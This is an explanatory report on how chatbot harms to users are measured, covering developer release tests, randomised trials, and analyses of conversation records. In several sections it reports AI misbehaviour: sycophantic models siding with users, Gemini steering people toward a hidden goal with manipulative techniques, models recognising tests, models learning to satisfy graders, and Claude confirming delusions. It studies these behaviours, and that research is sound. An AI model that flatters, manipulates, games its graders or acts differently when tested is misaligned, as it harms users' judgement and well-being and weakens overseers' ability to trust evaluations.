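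OpenAI says that ChatGPT can estimate a user's age from how they use it. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and tried over many days to get them switched to the teen version. None switched, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A child with such an account would get the adult rules, so the score for under-18s would not apply to them. This is a failure of the product around the model, and a test that begins by telling the model the user's age cannot detect it.

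A test can easily include a user's age, but diagnoses, past suicide attempts and having no one else to talk to are harder to include, because a chatbot may not know about them and a company may not want to collect them. OpenAI has partly addressed this with a safeguard it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. In the Astra card, it reports also running its self-harm and violence tests with this safeguard. In those tests, usually no single message reveals what the user intends.

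### How Anthropic tests for the same harms

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also tests how its models reply to people in distress. According to its account of how it protects users' wellbeing, it writes single messages for these tests and sorts them into three groups. In the first, the risk is clear, as when somebody in crisis asks for details of a method of self-harm. The second contains harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, to check whether a model refuses too readily. The third contains ambiguous messages, which may involve fiction, research or a remark that might be a sign of distress. Anthropic runs these tests without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user writes anything, to see the model's own tendencies.

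The 2026 Claude cards report tests of both single messages and longer conversations. Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing and child safety, but Anthropic found its replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous). Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests mixed. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns.

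The two developers' scores should not be compared, because each uses its own policies, prompts and graders. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that even its own earlier scores are generally not comparable with the new ones, since policies, graders and datasets change. The 0.976 of October 2025 is therefore not part of a continuous series up to the present. Readers can still compare two models in the same card, or several developers' models, including Gemini, in an outside test such as Transluce's.

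### Harms to users, measured on replies

All these tests concern things that happen to people, but they measure what a model writes, not what happens to a human participant. By the DeepMind team's definition, developers have therefore not begun to fill the human interaction layer, which Weidinger and Isaac found thinly covered in 2023.

| Tests | Harms to users | Method | People taking part as users | Measure of effects on society |
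|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Emotional reliance, mental health, self-harm; stricter rules for under-18s | Hard conversations from real use, and simulated users; replies graded against policy | None | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | User wellbeing and child safety | Single messages and longer conversations; share of acceptable replies | None | None; a test on election integrity also grades replies |
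| Transluce, Gemini and models from seven other developers | Responses to suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania | 157 simulated users; automated judges | None | None |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT for Teens | Missed crisis referrals, self-harm, friend-like behaviour | Over 4,000 prompts on test accounts, before and after a product change | Testers posing as teenagers | None |

The OpenAI tests grade only the model's replies, even though many of the conversations come from real use. The new model's reply goes to the grader and never reaches the person who wrote the messages, so the tests can't show whether it would have calmed them down or made things worse. The clinicians who help write a policy or check a grader's labels are raters, not users.

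Anthropic's election test raises the same issue at the level of society. It counts how many of Claude's replies failed or came close to failing, and Opus 5 had fewer of both than Opus 4.8. The test does not measure what voters believed or did.

The classification matters because people base claims about safety on the scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short public summary for GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The tests support this as a claim about the model's replies, but applying it to users also requires assuming that people who receive better replies come to less harm. That assumption is plausible, and for some replies it is close to obvious, since giving a suicidal person a method is wrong whatever happens next. It is much less certain for emotional reliance. Somebody could talk to ChatGPT for five hours a day and withdraw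 from their friends even if every reply complied with the policy. Somebody else could receive an overly affectionate message, find it silly and close the app without coming to harm.

### Why developers rely on these tests

Transluce gives two reasons for using simulations before a release. The first is that the obvious alternative would be to test an unfinished model on people in crisis, which no ethics board would approve. The second is that simulations allow more control. In real use, no two people have the same conversation, so a difference in outcome may come from the person rather than the model.

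Output-graded tests are also fast. Once a company has the conversations and the grader, it can run them on every new version. The tests for under-18s and the simulated mental health conversations appear in OpenAI's card of 7 October 2026 and again in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out 19 days later and covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A study that followed users for even a month would have taken longer than the time between the two cards.

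Release tests may be most useful for showing developers what to fix. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It changed the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai. This largely fixed the problems, and Anthropic began work on a more lasting correction in training. A survey showing that Claude users had become lonelier would have measured harm more directly, but it would have come later, and engineers couldn't have used it to identify which replies to change.

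A fix made in a system prompt applies to one product, so people who reach the same model through another company's app do not get it. Transluce also found that, apart from banners directing people to help, models were not generally safer in consumer chatbots than through the developer interface. This is a reason to test the repaired product rather than assume the repair worked everywhere, though it does not contradict Anthropic, which was describing specific problems in specific models.

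### Where the scores can mislead

The best-known weakness is the selection of cases, which OpenAI acknowledges in each of these cards. Hard cases make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. They also come from failures the company has already noticed, so the set will not include a harm that nobody recognised in earlier conversations. Transluce added the test for creative writing about suicide because it came across the behaviour during its study.

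OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most mental health evaluations have concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about ordinary conversations on stress, difficult relationships or how to support a friend. The company's new open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, covers that wider range and grades replies on helpfulness as well as safety. It better reflects what people use chatbots for, but it still grades only the replies.

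The grader makes mistakes too, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose that a grader wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad replies and wrongly fails 5 per cent of good ones, and that 98 out of 100 replies are acceptable. It will flag about 7 replies in every 100, of which 5 are good, so most of the apparent failures would be the grader's errors. A difference between two models that score 0.93 and 0.95 would then be hard to interpret. A harder problem than these random errors arises if a developer trains its model with a similar grader, because the model may learn to write whatever that grader passes, including bad replies. This is the danger of optimising a partial measure that Hadfield-Menell and Zhuang described.

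Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. 华尔街见闻 reports that OpenAI found the October versions of GPT-6 increasingly able to recognise tests. The finding comes from tests of whether the models respect access restrictions, and nobody has shown that this ability affects conversations about mental health. But a simulated user whose crisis unfolds too neatly could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

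Release tests also need a passing score. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) lists the tests used to assess whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. The GPT-6 Astra card mentions a safety bar for replies to people in distress, but does not give the score needed to meet it where it introduces the tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires 95 per cent on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of them after the launch of teen mode. The institute chose that threshold itself and did not base it on any measurement of teenagers. Deciding how many missed referrals are tolerable would require knowing what happens to the teenagers whom ChatGPT does not refer.

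## Controlled experiments with human participants

To learn how a chatbot affects its users, researchers can run a randomised experiment, in which they assign participants at random to different versions of the chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the chatbot or from chance. A statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

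### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

In March 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people in the United States and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed the study. The researchers excluded people for reasons that included missing three daily tasks in a row within a week and averaging fewer than ten messages per session.

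Each participant was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining a mode with a kind of conversation. The mode was text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some people could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some received a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

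The trial measured four self-reported outcomes: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life). The table gives the main results in points on each scale, adjusted for each person's starting score, age and gender.

| Outcome and scale | Average at start | More daily time (one standard deviation) | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal instead of open-ended topics |
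|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | 3.23 | −0.05 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The best-known finding is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to talk, above a five-minute minimum. Heavy use may make people lonely, but people who are becoming lonely may also talk to ChatGPT more, and a third event, such as losing a job in the second week, could cause both. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not account for differences that arose during the month. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomise the time itself, for example by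 assigning some people five minutes a day and others an hour.

The association is also small. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above the average scored a tenth of a point higher on a five-point dependence scale. Even heavy use in this trial was light compared with the cases that worry people. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial is a weak basis for predicting what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

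Mode and topic were randomised, so those results are firmer, but the apparent benefits of voice in the table hold only when the analysis compares people who spent equal time. Voice led people to talk longer, with averages of 5.56 minutes a day for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one, against 4.35 for text. Because six minutes is unusually long for text but average for voice, people who talk for that long by text may differ from those who do so by voice. Adjusting for time therefore loses some of the comparability that randomisation provided. It also leaves out any harm that voice might do by keeping people talking. A company choosing a default mode would want to know the total effect, including the extra minutes.

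Every group in the trial used a chatbot. Across all nine groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain this as well as ChatGPT could. The trial first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so it would have missed a jump in the first few days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group that played word games for three weeks while the others talked to a companion chatbot. Four weeks later, the researchers checked how many people in each group had carried on.

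The trial still found that, for the same daily time spent, text users reported slightly more loneliness, dependence and problematic use than voice users did. Fang and colleagues also had a language model classify ChatGPT's messages, and text scored best on most measures. In text, 47 per cent of messages were empathetic, against 43 per cent with the engaging voice and 29 per cent with the neutral one. Only 3 per cent of text messages ignored the user's boundaries, against 14 per cent with the engaging voice. A developer with only these scores would probably have picked text as the safest mode.

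OpenAI could have run the trial on an unreleased model, since participants signed in with accounts that the researchers had set up. The payments alone, at $100 for each person who finished, came to about $98,000, which is little for a company of that size. Time is the bigger obstacle, because OpenAI now publishes system cards in quick succession. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) pair the trial with an analysis of how people really use the product in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, and regard the two methods as complementary.

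### Flattery, warmth and judgement

Experiments on flattering chatbots can be much shorter, because some of the effects appear after one conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began with an ordinary output-graded test of 11 models. They measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done:

endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that reject it)

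On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested whether this flattery affects users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right than those who didn't, and about half a point lower for willingness to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes,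 at up to two points for being in the right, which is a reason to trust the live chat results more. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use the flattering model again.

How participants judged the dispute depended on whether the reply took their side. A warm, human-sounding tone made no difference, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply. A developer could therefore make a flattering model sound less warm and more formal without reducing how much its advice distorts users' judgment.

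The size of the live-chat effect is harder to interpret because the comparison chatbot was not neutral. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap could come from flattery making people feel more in the right, from criticism making them feel less so, or from both. Nobody established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

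Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot as the comparison, running its replies through the model a second time to remove validating language. In the longest of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

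By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In their data, the drop in satisfaction was associated with how understood people felt by the chatbot compared with humans, rather than with how understood they felt by the chatbot alone.

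These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The flattering and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four primary outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself). In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not blame the other party in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one. This does not contradict the earlier work, because blaming the other party is different from feeling in the right, but it suggests that part of the one-point gap came from the disapproving chatbot.

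A grader can count how often a model takes the user's side but cannot detect whether the user has become slightly less content with their friends. Asking users for ratings would not help either, since 54.6 per cent of the 500 people who tried all three styles without labels wanted to continue with the flattering one.

Developers could easily run the single-conversation experiments before a release. Cheng's team paid participants $4 for a 20-minute session, so 800 participants cost about $3,200, plus payments to people who had no suitable conflict to discuss. A three-week study is a larger commitment, but a developer could run it alongside other tests.

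### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion experiments have involved far more people, partly because a conversation of under ten minutes is often enough. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 19 models could change people's minds on 707 political issues, with 76,977 British adults as participants. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

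The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version. It also moved opinion more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), both of which were thought to be larger. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and differed in the training that follows the initial learning from text, so a developer can change how persuasive its product is through an update that looks routine. About 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Giving the model personal information to tailor its arguments added less than half a point on average, which lends little support to fears about such tailoring.

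Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Telling the model to focus on information produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

A later experiment weakens the case for grading replies by counting their claims, although an automated grader can do this and the count roughly tracks how far opinions move. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with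 a chat on a neutral subject, persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

The strategies that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, the fact-heavy one was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. This strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for one that let the model combine every technique. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

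Hackenburg and colleagues report a correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions of 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions, and 0.18 across the eight strategies. These figures are imprecise because there are so few data points. By the usual formula, the 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. The reversal for the fact-heavy strategy is more useful evidence that a change in opinions can't be assumed to lead to a change in actions.

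Google DeepMind researchers have studied the question about reply grading directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants took a position on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations to which people could donate, and explained this afterwards.

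A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering their choice. For half of this group, the team instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, the team told it not to deceive. The team then measured how often Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique and, separately, how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

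In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained manipulative techniques when the model was instructed to use them, and 8.8 per cent when it was not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but there was no significant difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, though these were simple correlations. A grader who counted manipulative phrases would have rated the version instructed to manipulate as far more dangerous, although it was not detectably more influential. By Akbulut and colleagues' definition, that version still did more wrong, because manipulation disrespects people's reasoning whether or not it succeeds.

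Results for one subject or country did not reliably predict results for another. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The team also generated artificial conversations to enlarge its data, and Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in those than with real people. Tests with simulated users, which developers now rely on, may therefore not match how a model behaves with real people.

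These tests can be part of a model release, as Google has already shown with Gemini 3 Pro. The paper describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the model card, the document Google published with the model. The main limit is ethical, since an experimenter may tempt people with an imaginary supplement but may not talk them out of taking real medicine.

### Companionship over several weeks

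Attachment takes longer to form than an opinion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began the conversations, 91 per cent reached the last session, a much higher rate than in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

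The researchers wanted to vary how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship, in the way that a drug trial varies the dose. Instructions in words are unreliable for this, because a user can talk the model out of them. The team instead changed the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector:

steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

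The researchers had trained the vector so that adding it made Llama 3.1 70B warmer, more personal and more likely to talk about feelings, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five values of λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

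People given the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more likely to want AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points. Participants found these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A month of use brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health. People who talked about their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

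Kirk and colleagues also looked at changes in individual participants. Over the month, about 23 per cent came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder at parting from it, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern does not amount to a diagnosis of addiction. Most participants did not show it, so an average across the trial would conceal it.

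Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. A grader who scored replies for excessive warmth would have rated the warmest version as the riskiest, even though the version at λ = 0.5 produced more attachment. The team also placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, in the range where attachment was still rising with warmth.

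Warmth and flattery are also harder to separate in a real model than in Cheng's experiments. When the researchers raised λ from −1.5 to +1.5 in a benchmark, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 per cent. Some of the apparent effect of warmth in the trial may therefore come from the model agreeing with participants.

A developer could run this trial on an unreleased model, and more easily than an outsider, because steering requires access to the model's internals. Ratings from one session would have recorded the 11-point advantage but missed its decline, so they are not a substitute for the trial. Developers commonly train their models on short-term preferences of this sort. The Oxford team also ran a separate trial with a single session and a follow-up a month later, in which the warmer versions left no lasting wish for AI companionship. Its participants came from the same pool,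 but the team did not randomly assign them between the two trials, so comparisons between one session and a month are only suggestive.

### Average users and short periods

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the chatbot's behaviour at random, so they can say that flattery, persuasion or warmth caused the differences between groups. However, the participants were mostly ordinary adults who were paid to take part, and it is unclear how far the results apply to people who seek out a chatbot on their own. The results of the MIT and OpenAI trial also leave out 61 per cent of those who enrolled. If people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, results from the remaining 981 would make ChatGPT look safer than it was.

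Samples of this size also provide little information about rare disasters. Even if none of 981 participants had a psychotic episode during the month, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people). ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, according to Phang and colleagues, and 3 in 1,000 of them would be 1.2 million people. An experiment large enough to rule out such a rate would be expensive, and recruiting people at risk would raise the ethical problem that Transluce described.

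Vulnerable people may not react more strongly to everything. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery had no greater effect on people with weaker social ties, and Cheng and colleagues found that it affected people across personality types. But those studies measured mild changes in attitude, and the causes of a crisis may differ.

The longest of these trials ran for about a month, but some surveys cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and questioned them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 users answered the second time, and the researchers corrected statistically for those who didn't. Participants had chosen to use the chatbot themselves, so the survey has the same weakness as the finding about time in the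 MIT and OpenAI trial. Those who kept using the chatbot for a year may have had other reasons to withdraw from people.

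## What records of real use show about emotional reliance

People who talk to a chatbot for hours, or during a crisis, rarely take part in experimental trials, but the chatbot's company has records of their conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched these records for signs of emotional reliance. Such passive monitoring covers far more people than any experiment, though it rarely isolates a cause.

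### How OpenAI searched three million conversations

In the study that accompanied the trial, Phang and colleagues searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for affective cues, meaning signs that emotion played a real part in the exchange. They used 25 automated classifiers, each of which has a language model read a conversation and answer a question about it with "yes", "no" or "unsure". One question is whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name such as "honey".

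Five of the questions are broad and concern loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. Of the 20 narrower questions, 12 concern the user's messages (such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions), six concern the chatbot's messages (such as whether it claims to be sentient) and two concern an exchange between them. The software applies a narrow question only if the answer to a related broad one was "yes". This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but if a broad question is wrongly answered "no", the software can miss what the narrow ones would have detected.

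To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. The system kept only the labels and attached them to an internal user number, so the researchers could follow one person's labels over time but couldn't check a surprising label against the conversation. OpenAI had tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, and Phang and colleagues present the results as a description of broad patterns that includes some misclassified conversations.

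A survey provides a partial check on the classifiers. In November 2024, 4,076 users answered a pop-up questionnaire, and about 400 of them had mostly English conversations that the researchers could compare with their answers. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend more often set off both the broad classifiers and the narrower ones for affection and seeking support. The classifiers therefore detect something that users also report about themselves, but this comparison doesn't measure how often the classifiers are wrong.

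### A small group within the heavy users

The main analysis covers only English conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT and hear it answer. Phang and colleagues chose voice because they expected it to be more emotional than text, and a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations seemed to confirm this. Most classifiers returned "yes" 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. But the trial, which assigned people to voice or text, found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation seem to tend to choose voice.

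To find heavy users, Phang and colleagues selected the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages each day and kept following everyone they had selected. About 6,000 of these people spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most users set off most of the classifiers in less than 1 per cent of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth of users set them off regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of affective use.

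They don't say how large that share is. They also ranked users separately for each classifier, so the users ChatGPT most often called "honey" may not be the ones who became distressed when it was unavailable. Still, the pattern is clear enough that averages across all users are a poor guide to emotional reliance.

The researchers also looked for changes over time in users with at least 14 days of activity. The signals stayed level or declined for most of these users but rose for a small group. People joined the list on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so they would probably have used ChatGPT less afterwards anyway, which makes the decline less reassuring. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the increases were caused by the model or by something in the person's life, such as a divorce.

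### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

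These small percentages represent many people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million people a week, so 0.07 per cent would be about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent about 1.2 million.

OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in method can have a large effect on the results when events are so rare. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of them, along with one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 693 people correctly and about 999 by mistake, so the estimate would be 0.17 per cent instead of 0.07. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimates.

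A weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if the same users showed signs of attachment every week, to 7.8 per cent, if they were different people each week. It matters a good deal whether ChatGPT has a small group of people who are attached to it all year or a large group who each show signs of attachment for a single week.

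These estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. As OpenAI points out, distress and mental illness exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some users in crisis. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to that number, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use it. The estimates do show that the difficult situations in OpenAI's release tests come up many times a day.

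### Affective conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counts conversations instead of users. The company started with about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025, removed those in which people wanted a piece of writing, such as a story or a blog post, and had a language model sort the rest. About 2.9 per cent were affective, a category that included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent.

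Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than one in ten of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Anthropic also compared the mood of the user's first three messages with that of the last three, and found that conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. This slightly eases the concern that Claude drags people into despair. But people often open with their problem and then discuss it in calmer words, so some of the improvement may reflect that pattern rather than a better mood. The comparison also doesn't show whether people still felt better after the conversation ended.

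According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), human raters and Claude agreed on the type of conversation 84.3 per cent of the time, in a check of 100 conversations that users had chosen to share. This is decent agreement for such a blurry subject, but rare categories need better. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 per cent of ordinary conversations as affective, these errors would make up about a third of the 2.9 per cent of conversations classified as affective.

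According to the appendix, no affective category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few heavy users also did not drive the results. The apparent conflict with what Phang and colleagues found mostly reflects the sampling. Anthropic drew conversations at random, so somebody who talks to Claude every night may appear in the sample only once. The company acknowledges that it could not study emotional dependency because it did not follow individual users.

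### Conversations in which users give up their judgement

Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for a more worrying problem, disempowerment, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the team measured the potential for each of these. A conversation counts as severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, or the user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.

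A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-point scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. It also graded four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: attachment, dependency, vulnerability, and treating Claude as an authority. Severe attachment means a user's sense of self has become tied to the chatbot, and severe dependency means they say they can't get through the day without it.

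Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three harms, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Anthropic, in its own summary of the study, reports rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, much more than average. Users typically took part willingly. They asked Claude whether their partner was manipulative or what to text back, and returned for more instructions after it answered.

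More than 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts a grade of "severe" as agreement even when the human chose "moderate". Moderate potential for distorted beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the classifier had wrongly graded just one in 20 moderate cases as severe, those errors would explain about a quarter of the severe cases. The rates are best read as orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

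The team also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable, although with events this rare, false alarms could also make the figures too high.

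The records also omit anything a user doesn't mention. In conversations with moderate or severe dependency, about a quarter of users appeared to have no working support from other people. But some may have had support they never mentioned, and someone who types that nobody cares may have had a bad day. The team also judged each conversation separately. *Affective AI Safety*, by Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), argues that emotional harm often builds up over weeks or months, without any single reply that an evaluator could call wrong. If so, a study that looks at conversations in isolation will miss much of the harm, no matter how good its classifier is.

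User ratings don't fill this gap. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Anthropic can't say why. Newer models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so people sent fewer complaints about them and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated.

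### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The same signs | Messages | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, April 2025 data | Affective conversations of all kinds | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, April 2025 data | Companionship and roleplay | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
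| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 data | Severe attachment | Conversations | About 0.08% (1 in 1,200) |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 data | Severe reliance or dependency | Conversations | About 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |

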